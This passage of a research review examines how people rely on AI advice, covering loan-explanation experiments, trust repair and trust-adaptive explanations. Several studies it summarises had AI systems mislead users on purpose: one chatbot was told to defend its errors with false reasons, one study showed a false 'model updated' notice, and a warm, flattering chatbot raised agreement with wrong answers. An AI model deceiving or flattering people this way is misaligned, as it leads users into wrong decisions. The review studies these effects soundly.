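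In a smaller study before the main experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people each answer three questions in free conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. The participants then went through the questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, twice after ChatGPT had given the right answer in the new conversation. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

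## Follow-up questions to the AI in loan decisions

The 16 people who chatted freely with ChatGPT in the study by Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so their results cannot show whether a conversation works better than an explanation that people only read. The most direct test is the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). They recruited 306 people online and gave each of them ten loan applications. For each application, participants read eleven facts about the applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They also named the three facts that had mattered most to them and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict, which for most participants came with some form of explanation, and decided again.

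The verdicts came from a model trained with XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees. The researchers picked the ten applications so that the model was right on seven, which was somewhat better than the roughly 60 percent that 20 people got right without the AI in a pilot study. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong verdicts, so showing its confidence would not have exposed those two errors.

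### What a user could ask

Four of the five groups could get explanations, and all four drew on the same five methods.

| The user asks | What comes back |
|---|---|
| how one fact, such as income, affects verdicts in general | a chart of the model's predictions as that fact varies, with a short description |
| which facts counted most for this applicant | a chart ranking all the facts, with a short description |
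| what smallest change would reverse the verdict | a sentence naming the change |
| what the verdict would be for an altered application | the model's verdict on the new version |
| which steps led to the verdict | a diagram of the decision path, with a short description |

The dashboard group opened these explanations from tabs. A second group used a scripted dialogue, picking a question from buttons and menus and reading the reply before picking another. They had to view at least two kinds of explanation before moving on.

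Participants in a third group had a similar dialogue built around the three facts they had named in their first decision. If a participant had named income, the assistant could offer to show how income affects verdicts. After some of the other explanations, it told participants how their three facts figured in the AI's reasoning. The researchers hoped this comparison would make participants think more critically about the advice.

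The last group could type anything to an agent running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. GPT-4 chose which of the five methods to run and described the result in prose. The loan advice still came from the XGBoost model, not GPT-4.

A participant who doubted a rejection could therefore ask which facts had counted most, then what would have reversed the decision, and then test a higher income. As in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the answers describe only how the model behaves. They add no evidence about whether the applicant would repay the loan, so a user could catch a wrong decision only by knowing enough about lending to see that the model had weighed something badly.

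### More switching, same accuracy

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | Agreement fraction | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted dialogue | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Dialogue about the user's reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 45 |
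| GPT-4 agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 62 |

People with any kind of explanation switched to the AI's answer far more often than people without one (p = 0.001). They also kept fewer of their own right answers, as measured by RSR (p < 0.001). RSR was lowest with the GPT-4 agent, significantly lower than with the dashboard.

The evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice is weaker. RAIR was highest with the scripted dialogue, but the overall difference between groups (p = 0.026) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0125, which they had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly either (p = 0.059), and no group reached the 70 percent that people would have scored by accepting every verdict.

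RSR is based on very little data here because only three verdicts were wrong. Without explanations, the standard deviation of RSR was 0.46, close to the 0.50 it would be if everyone scored either 0 or 1, so most participants probably had at most one qualifying case. The averages also depend on how the researchers counted people who had none.

The agreement fraction and accuracy use all ten decisions, so they provide a useful check. Let x be the share of right verdicts that participants' final answers matched, and y the share of wrong verdicts. With seven right verdicts in ten and only two possible answers,

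agreement = 0.7x + 0.3y

accuracy = 0.7x + 0.3(1 − y)

Solving for the two unknowns gives

x = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) ÷ 1.4

y = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Group | Matched right verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted dialogue | 90% | 87% |
| Dialogue about the user's reasons | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 agent | 87% | 93% |

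These figures are accurate to within about two percentage points because the published averages are rounded. They confirm the pattern in RSR. Even without explanations, people matched most of the AI's wrong verdicts, partly because they often made the same mistakes. The average GPT-4 user matched 0.8 more right verdicts out of seven than people without explanations, and 0.7 more wrong ones out of three. These differences nearly cancel out, so accuracy barely changed while reliance on wrong advice rose by 23 points.

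The researchers added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study. They also recruited its participants separately, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Aishwarya's (2023) thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, had already reported an experiment with the other four groups and the same total of 245 people. The thesis and the later article appear to describe the same data, so they should count as one result, which concerns the effect of explanations and not of repetition.

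### Dialogue, fluent text and time

The dashboard and the scripted dialogue offered the same five explanations, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of dialogue. The dialogue group had a higher RAIR (0.60 against 0.50) and a lower RSR (0.23 against 0.29), but neither difference was significant. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports in its abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant advantage in either. With about 60 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

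Comparing the scripted dialogue with the GPT-4 agent would isolate the effect of fluent text. RSR was 0.23 with the script and 0.11 with GPT-4, but the researchers do not report this difference as significant. The significant comparison is between GPT-4 and the dashboard, which differ in dialogue, fluency and several other respects.

GPT-4 users sent 1,946 messages, about three per application, and only around 40 percent were based on the suggested questions. Some users asked the agent whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, but a reply would be a second piece of advice rather than an explanation of the first. GPT-4 users also opened the chart of a fact's general effect only 3.6 times on average, compared with about 14 times in the two scripted groups, and made more use of explanations about the individual applicant. The script always listed its options in the same order, which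 may explain some of this gap.

The five groups also differed in how long they took, from 22 minutes to 62, and RSR was lower in each slower group (0.57, 0.29, 0.26, 0.23, 0.11). Longer exposure to the AI's reasoning, or fatigue, would explain the group averages as well as fluency does. Participants had little financial reason to stay alert, since they received a flat £4 for an expected half hour plus 5 pence for each right decision. By the cost-of-checking rule from the previous section, checking a verdict that is wrong 30 percent of the time was worth at most 1.5 pence. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give everyone the same explanations for the same length of time and vary only the wording or the chance to ask questions.

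In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), participants looked at fixed explanations of neural networks and then discussed them with a human expert, which removed the influence of an AI's fluent prose. The conversation improved their collaboration with the AI and their self-reported comprehension, acceptance and trust. The researchers measured whether participants could use the explanations to pick the most accurate of three models, which is a different skill from spotting which of one model's answers are wrong. An expert can also notice and correct someone's misreading of a chart, which a menu of fixed replies cannot do.

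Other research on interactive explanations is mixed. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites evidence that they can improve people's actual understanding of a system, but take longer and leave users less satisfied. It also cites a study in which adapting explanations to the user did not consistently make them work better. Similarly, the dialogue about users' own reasons in the loan experiment did no better than the ordinary script.

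### The illusion of explanatory depth

The researchers attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something better than one does. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002. People will say they know how a zip works, for example, but rate their understanding lower after trying to write out the mechanism step by step. A loan dashboard could have a similar effect. Someone who has seen three charts about a verdict may feel that they know why the AI reached it, and accept it for that reason. Fluent prose would strengthen that feeling.

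Two results support this account. For the first, the researchers compared the three facts each participant called most important with the model's ranking. GPT-4 users matched the ranking significantly less well than the three other groups with explanations, although they opened the chart that contains it more often than the scripted groups did. They knew less about the model than the others did and accepted more of its mistakes.

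The second result is that participants who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts tended to have a lower RSR (r = −0.29), meaning they were worse at holding on to a right answer. RSR also tended to be lower among participants who found the explanations more useful (r = −0.30).

However, actual understanding has the same relationship with RSR. Participants whose three facts matched the model's ranking more closely also had a lower RSR (r = −0.30), a higher RAIR and higher accuracy. An illusion of understanding cannot explain why people who knew which facts the model ranked highest followed its wrong advice. A simpler explanation is that they adopted its criteria, because someone who has learned to judge applicants as the model does will agree with it whether it is right or wrong.

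The trust ratings don't fit the illusion well either. GPT-4 users tended to rate the system as less understandable and less trustworthy than the other groups with explanations did, but the differences were not significant. A general willingness to trust automation could also explain the correlations, since participants with more of it tended to rate their own understanding higher and have a lower RSR.

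The experiment did not measure the illusion itself, the gap between how well people think they understand the AI and how well they do. A direct test would ask participants to rate their understanding, predict the AI's verdicts on new applications and then rate their understanding again. If the illusion causes overreliance, people with a large gap should accept more wrong verdicts, and making them aware of the gap should lead them to accept fewer. Until someone runs such a test, the illusion remains a plausible hypothesis. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) repeats the warning that fluent language models could strengthen the illusion, but it cites the loan experiment for this, so it is not independent support.

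### Questions to a chatbot that defends its errors

The verdicts on the loan applicants were fixed, and participants could question only the reasons for them. With an ordinary chatbot, people can dispute the answer itself. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave deliberately wrong information. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors and to give convincing but false reasons if asked.

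A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low overreliance. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the survival ranking, they measured how much further people's rankings were from an expert's with the chatbot than without it.

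In trip planning, people who overrelied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text. In the survival ranking, heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. People who overrelied less were also more likely to start the article and trip tasks by reading the instructions closely.

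During the survival ranking, nine participants, all in groups with high overreliance, paused for a long time on the task page and then typed, deleted and retyped a question to the chatbot. Their questions show that they had noticed problems. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant described asking the chatbot for the answer, arguing about the points of disagreement and then changing their mind because "it convinced me".

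These participants noticed that something was wrong but did not check it elsewhere. They questioned the AI that had made the error, which had been instructed not to back down. In the study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT was free to change its answer, and two participants corrected a mistake after it did so. Follow-up questions may therefore help mainly when the system can detect its own error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real models can correct themselves, but point out that strong models have also stuck to obvious mistakes.

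The kind of question people ask may also affect their reliance. One participant with low overreliance asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used there, then worked out a ranking alone. Several participants who overrelied heavily asked for the ranking and then discussed it. A person can use facts about the moon to reason towards a ranking, but when given a defence of a finished ranking, they can mostly just agree or disagree. The evidence for this difference is a few participants' descriptions of what they did.

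The study cannot show that asking questions caused overreliance, because people who struggled with the task may have both asked more questions and accepted more of the AI's advice. The pattern of hesitation appeared in one task and at one segment length, in an analysis where the researchers kept 54 of 154 groups of segments. The finding therefore needs to be tested again with new participants. The researchers did not test repetition or compare explanations with no explanations.

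### A search engine within reach

People who doubt a chatbot can usually look elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions with four possible answers each, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which got three right and three wrong. For the mirror question, it said either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

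Of the 199 participants, 87 percent used at least one source beyond the answer they were shown. Checking varied almost entirely by person rather than by question: 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot again.

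Participants with more trust in the chatbot were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. Overreliance and underreliance therefore both persisted even though every participant could easily use a search engine. Because no group lacked search, the experiment cannot show how much worse participants would have done without it.

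Overall, participants were slightly more likely to answer correctly when they sent more messages than they usually did (p = 0.037). This chatbot could search the web and had no instructions to defend its errors, unlike the one in the survival task. But the number of messages had no detectable relationship with whether people accepted a wrong first answer (p = 0.93). Neither did the number of ordinary websites they visited (p = 0.50), perhaps because the researchers had written questions on which online sources conflict. In one question, about the first country to recognise internet access as a human right, the answer depends on a fine legal distinction, so accepting the chatbot's "wrong" date was not unreasonable.

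Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than participants with the neutral chatbot (p = 0.030). The statistical model implies that a typical participant accepted roughly a third of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and half of the warm one's. Warmth seems to have raised agreement in general, because it multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). The study varied the chatbot's style and accuracy, and did not test explanations or repetition.

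### A decision with no right answer

In a donation experiment, by contrast, conversation did not detectably change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. The analysis covers 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

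| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences was significant. The comparison between ChatGPT and no advice (p = 0.11) is consistent with anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so a modest effect remains possible. Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more convincing than the human advisers (5.0 against 3.5) and more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation. As in the earlier studies of trust, participants' ratings did not match their behaviour.

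ChatGPT did little to persuade participants to change their plans, so the result does not show that people can resist a persuasive AI. It endorsed participants' plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Participants' plans before the chat accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they gave.

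A donation also has no correct amount, so nobody can say whether a participant who kept to their plan resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. RAIR, RSR and overreliance therefore have no meaning here. Every extra explanation in the loan experiment supported a verdict that might differ from the user's own, whereas the donation conversation mostly supported what the user already wanted to do and had little to change. The donation experiment did not vary whether the advice came with reasons, and each person made only one decision, so it did not test the effect of explanations or repetition.

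## The same AI adviser over many cases in one session

Participants in the donation experiment made only one decision, so they could not learn how good their adviser was. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) had participants estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI's accuracy was high for some participants and low for others, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. A longer paper, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), also reports a replication with comparable results.

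Participants trusted and relied on the accurate AI more. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and trust in the accurate AI rose. Few people know the right sentence for a crime, so participants must have had some other sign of the AI's accuracy, such as the true sentence or implausible advice.

People relied more on the AI when its explanations were human-like rather than abstract, but only when the AI was accurate. This pattern is helpful, since people gain more from following a good adviser, but it does not show that they could tell the AI's better estimates from its worse ones. The experiments compared two forms of explanation, so they also cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

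Kahr and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more in earlier cases trusted it more in later ones. Trust and reliance in earlier cases also each predicted the other in later cases. Some of this may be carry-over from one case to the next, but the same correlations would appear if some people were more trusting than others throughout.

### Four effects of repeated exposure

People may learn to use the advice better while also reading it less carefully, and these opposite changes can leave the average steady. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure. They define four effects that a trial could measure at any point in a series of cases.

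Suppose four groups of travellers judge their twentieth hotel review. Those who have never had the AI tool are right 65 percent of the time. Those who get its advice for the first time are right 73 percent of the time, and those who have had it for all 20 reviews are right 70 percent. Those who had it for the first 19 reviews but not the twentieth are right 60 percent of the time.

| Effect | Comparison | Example |
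|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first advice now, against never any advice | 73 − 65 = +8 |
| Habituation | advice all along, against first advice now | 70 − 73 = −3 |
| Global | advice all along, against never any advice | 70 − 65 = +5 |
| Skilling | advice until now and then none, against never any advice | 60 − 65 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show that the tool helps, but not that its benefit is shrinking or that people have become worse without it. The skilling effect is a form of carry-over, and it can also be positive if the advice teaches people something.

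Many trials instead give each person advice on a random half of their cases. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design is biased when earlier advice changes later behaviour, because people deciding cases without advice have already received it on others. If advice on half the cases changed the travellers as much as advice on every case, the measured benefit would be 10 points (70 percent against 60), twice the global effect.

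The same problem can arise when researchers vary explanations. Some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no explanation. Seeing explanations for other questions may have made the unexplained answers look suspicious. Someone who never saw an explanation might have accepted those answers more readily.

The size of such effects probably varies by setting. Wang and Baiocchi cite a field experiment in which a judge made pretrial release decisions with and without algorithmic advice. Its analysts found no evidence that advice in one case affected later decisions, but they acknowledged their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

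### Early and late errors

An error may matter more early in a session, when people have less experience with the adviser to weigh against it. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, which contained an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors and also recovered. The researchers suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

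Such tolerance is sensible when the AI is good, since one error among 14 cases is weak evidence about the next case, but it is risky if the AI has become worse. The doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which covers these experiments and another that ran over four sessions in two weeks, reports that early experiences can anchor people's reliance and leave it temporarily too high or too low when the AI's performance changes.

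*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes an experiment in which 68 participants saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each participant got one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give it feedback. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later. The recovery did not differ between the remedies. Since everyone got a remedy, all three may have helped equally or not at all, so an explanation might still speed up recovery. The experiment measured ratings of trust and reliability, not whether people followed wrong answers.

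*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied a longer run of errors. Of 300 people recruited online, half judged an AI's identifications of shapes and half judged its identifications of animals. Some items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or invented shapes, such as the "Tenectus". The AI was simulated, and it was right in 80 percent of the first ten trials, 20 percent of the next ten and 80 percent of the last ten. The experiment gave participants neither the right answers nor explanations, so it tested only repetition.

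Participants judged the AI by the items they knew. The odds that they accepted its answer on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when it had correctly identified the preceding familiar item as when it had not. Part of this difference may reflect the AI's good and bad stretches, since errors on familiar items were concentrated in the bad one. Judging the AI this way is reasonable if it is about equally good at both kinds of item, but on unfamiliar items participants were right about its answers only half the time, no better than guessing.

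Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale while the AI performed badly. Before the final ten trials, four of the five groups read a message in the AI's name: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that the model had been updated. Trust ended 0.7 points higher with the update notice than with no message, and higher than it had been at the start. Trust was higher after an apology than after a denial, but not significantly higher than with no message.

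The AI improved equally in every group, so its performance cannot explain the differences in trust. The update notice was false and came with a six-second delay to make it look authentic, so its effect may not come from the wording alone. The notice came just before a real improvement, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people would have been more sceptical of it before another bad stretch.

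### Explanations matched to the user's trust

If a user's trust changes over a session, an AI could adjust its explanations in response. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*. Each participant worked through 30 problems in the two-stage design, with advice from a simulated AI that showed its confidence as a percentage. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. The explanation for the next problem could depend on that rating.

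Lay participants with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions. Some had a calibrated AI, which was right 80 percent of the time when it showed 80 percent confidence. Others had an overconfident AI, which was right only about 80 percent of the time when it showed 95 percent confidence, according to the formula that generated its answers. Medical doctors, also recruited online, chose between four diagnoses for synthetic patients with advice from a calibrated AI.

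Srinivasan and Thomason first checked whether trust predicts reliance without explanations. They took every case where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's and grouped these cases by the participant's most recent trust rating. The correlation between trust and the fraction of cases where participants switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three settings. As trust rose, overreliance increased and underreliance decreased.

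These correlations are so high partly because they compare group averages rather than individual decisions. They also mix changes within a person with differences between people. A participant who always gives low ratings and never switches contributes to the pattern without any change in trust. The data therefore support using trust as a warning sign, but they do not show that changes in trust cause the errors.

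The main experiments compared three groups. One saw only the AI's answer and confidence. A second also saw an explanation every time. The third, the adaptive group, saw a supporting explanation only when their trust was 4 or lower. In a separate experiment, the adaptive group saw a counter-explanation only when their trust was above 8. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written both kinds in advance. A supporting explanation argued for the AI's answer in three or four sentences, whether or not the answer was right. A counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, without rejecting the answer.

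### What the 38 and 20 percent are relative to

*Adjust for Trust* reports up to 38 percent less inappropriate reliance and up to 20 percent higher accuracy in the adaptive group than in the group that saw no explanations. These figures cover only disagreements when trust was low (for supporting explanations) or high (for counter-explanations).

| Format | Error it targets | Fall in that error | Fall in total inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
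|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | underreliance | 13–31 | 9–38 | 10–19 |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | overreliance | 10–23 | 19–36 | 8–20 |

Each range runs from the smallest to the largest improvement in the three settings. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted, so it can be as high as 200 percent. When there are two options and the AI is right in half of the disagreements,

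accuracy on disagreements = 100 − total inappropriate reliance ÷ 2

A 38-point fall in the total then corresponds to a 19-point rise in accuracy. This matches the table and suggests its figures are percentage points. It also means the two headline numbers largely measure the same improvement.

The effect on a whole session is much smaller. If 10 of every 100 cases were disagreements at low trust, a gain of 19 points on them would raise overall accuracy by about 2 points. Across all disagreements, the adaptive groups still did better in almost every comparison, but by less, and Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those differences for significance.

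The ranges also show effects that the explanations were not meant to have. With supporting explanations, underreliance fell by at least 13 points in every setting, but the total of underreliance and overreliance fell by only 9 in one of them, so overreliance must have risen there by at least 4. With counter-explanations, the total fell by as much as 36 points in one setting, while overreliance fell by no more than 23 in any. People in that setting must therefore have also become much better at accepting right advice, with underreliance falling by at least 13 points. This is strange, because they were reading reasons to doubt the advice. They may have been reading everything more carefully, or the difference may be partly chance.

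### Lay participants

Each group had 30 lay participants, who got 67 percent of the science questions right without the AI. The calibrated AI was right on 71 percent and the overconfident one on 64 percent. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, which people distrusted most often.

Showing explanations on every question worked less well. With the calibrated AI, people who always saw supporting explanations rejected more correct advice when their trust was low than people who never saw any. People in the adaptive group saw the same kind of explanation when their trust was low, but rejected less correct advice. At those moments, the always-shown and adaptive groups differed only in what they had seen before, so people seem to have habituated to the explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to more misleading ones and reduce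 their trust in them. Similarly, with the overconfident AI, people who saw counter-explanations every time did worse when their trust was high than people who saw none.

The difference may also arise because explanations change trust itself, and therefore which people and cases count as low-trust. If supporting explanations raise most doubters' trust, only the most stubborn remain in the low-trust group, and their underreliance will be high. Randomisation made the experimental groups comparable at the start of the session, but not at each later moment of low trust.

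A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open language model that Meta released in 2024. It answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave the most common answer. Supporting explanations came from its reasoning for that answer, and counter-explanations came from any attempt that reached the other answer.

| Disagreements | Measure | No explanation | Adaptive explanations |
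|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high trust | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low trust | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The improvement is similar in size to those with the simulated AI, but the paper reports no significance test for it. When their trust was high, people still accepted more than 40% of wrong answers.

### Doctors

The doctors' groups were smaller, with 20 in each. Without AI advice, the doctors got 74 percent of the diagnoses right, slightly more than the AI's 71 percent. Doctors in the group without explanations accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

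Some of this reluctance was reasonable. The simulated AI's errors were random, so when the two disagreed, the doctor would have been right slightly more often than the AI. A doctor who ignored the confidence scores would therefore have done slightly better by always keeping the first diagnosis than by always switching.

Adaptive explanations improved the doctors' decisions at both low and high trust, by amounts within the ranges given above. Supporting explanations on every case lowered their final accuracy. Another group, which got supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust, had the highest accuracy and the lowest total inappropriate reliance of the four groups. The same was true of lay participants with the calibrated AI.

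The evidence from doctors is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all disagreements at low or high trust, so a doctor who distrusted the AI throughout counts many times. When they averaged by person instead, most groups of lay participants or doctors had fewer than ten people with enough cases at low or high trust. The researchers also relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors, and dropped those whose first answers were close to guessing. In practice, doctors seldom learn the right diagnosis a minute after making their own, so they would have less feedback on which to base their trust.

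### Timing, rarity and waiting

The adaptive explanations came at particular moments and less often than the constant ones. People may read explanations more carefully when they are rare. To separate timing from rarity, a study would need a group that gets the same number of explanations at random moments. Srinivasan and Thomason had no such group, so their results are stronger evidence for showing explanations only some of the time than for using trust to decide when.

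Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, and the wait alone could have made them think again. In a further experiment with lay participants and the calibrated AI, a forced ten-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced overreliance at high trust. A pause may therefore account for some of the benefit of counter-explanations at high trust, if they also came with a 15-second wait. A ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not reduce underreliance at low trust. People at low trust seem to have needed a reason to accept the advice, although the message gave them no extra time to consider the advice after seeing it.

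An ordinary AI system would also have to work out the user's trust without asking after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods on 30 sessions that they had not used to develop them. One method started at zero and updated an estimate after each case:

new estimate = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest case counts. With r = 0.3, one right answer followed by one wrong answer gives an estimate of −0.09, so the recent error slightly outweighs the earlier success. Other methods used the AI's accuracy over the last five cases, the gap between its accuracy and the user's, the AI's confidence, or a trained regression model.

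The regression model had the highest correlation with reported trust, at 0.51. No method scored above 0.50 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of true moments that the method finds. A method that scores 0.50 might miss half of the low-trust moments and be wrong in half of its warnings. It would then often give a supporting explanation to someone who already trusted the AI, which risks increasing overreliance. Asking people directly how much they trust the AI seems harmless by comparison. In a check with the science questions, accuracy was 62 percent when participants reported their trust and 60 percent when they did not.

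### Explanations compared with experience of the AI's accuracy

Srinivasan and Thomason gave everyone the right answers, so their participants could learn about the AI from its record as well as from its explanations. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, varied explanations and feedback on the right answers separately in two online experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated how likely two people who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They saw the couple's ages and races, their ratings of each other and a score for shared interests. They judged 12 couples alone and then revised each estimate after seeing a machine-learning model's prediction.

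A third of the participants got no explanation, a third learned which facts mattered most to the model in general, and a third learned which mattered most for each couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group also learned what the couple had really wanted. Explanations did not reliably change how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Outcome feedback increased this movement significantly and more reliably, but neither improved accuracy much.

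Ahn and colleagues found a likely reason in how far people revised their estimates. They allowed the weight of advice to be negative or greater than 1. Someone who starts at 40 percent and sees the AI predict 60 has a weight of 1.5 if they end at 70, and of −0.5 if they end at 30. Feedback made weights below 0 and above 1 more common. After people followed the AI and it turned out to be further from the truth than their own first guess, they relied on it much less in later cases and often moved their estimates away from its predictions.

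A single outcome is poor evidence about the quality of a probability forecast. If the AI correctly gives couples a 30 percent chance, about three in ten of them will still want a second date, and a participant who relies less on the AI after seeing one such couple is reacting to chance. Guo and colleagues object to measures of reliance for a similar reason. The experiment shows that experience has a larger effect than explanations on how much people rely on an AI, but ten scored cases did not teach participants when to rely on it.

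Lu and Yin, cited by Ahn and colleagues, found that people who get no feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Participants in a study by Pareek and colleagues did something similar when they judged the AI by familiar items. This works when people know the answers, but if they are confidently wrong, they will rate the AI lower for being right, and more cases will strengthen the mistake.

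### The AI's record on similar cases

People could also learn about the AI's accuracy from a record of its past performance. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), 272 participants each saw one of five displays of an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

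*Beyond Predictions* (2025) appears to be the original report of the same experiment. After a training phase, participants made 40 predictions about individuals described in tables, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Their bonus depended on their results, and they saw their total score at the end.

Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this to suggest that "calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation". Their result supports only part of that claim, by showing that people can use information about reliability without feeling that they understand the AI. But the experiment compared displays, not amounts of exposure, and an on-screen record of similar cases could just as well count as an explanation, one that describes when the AI fails instead of how it reaches its answers.

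A calculation shows why such a record can help when overall accuracy does not. Suppose the traveller's tool is right on 95 percent of long reviews, which make up 70 percent of the total, and on 45 percent of short ones. Its overall accuracy is then 80 percent. The traveller alone is right 65 percent of the time on both kinds. Knowing only the overall figure, the traveller does best to accept every label and scores 80 percent. Knowing the tool's record on each kind, they can follow it on long reviews, trust themselves on short ones and score

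0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 65 = 86 percent

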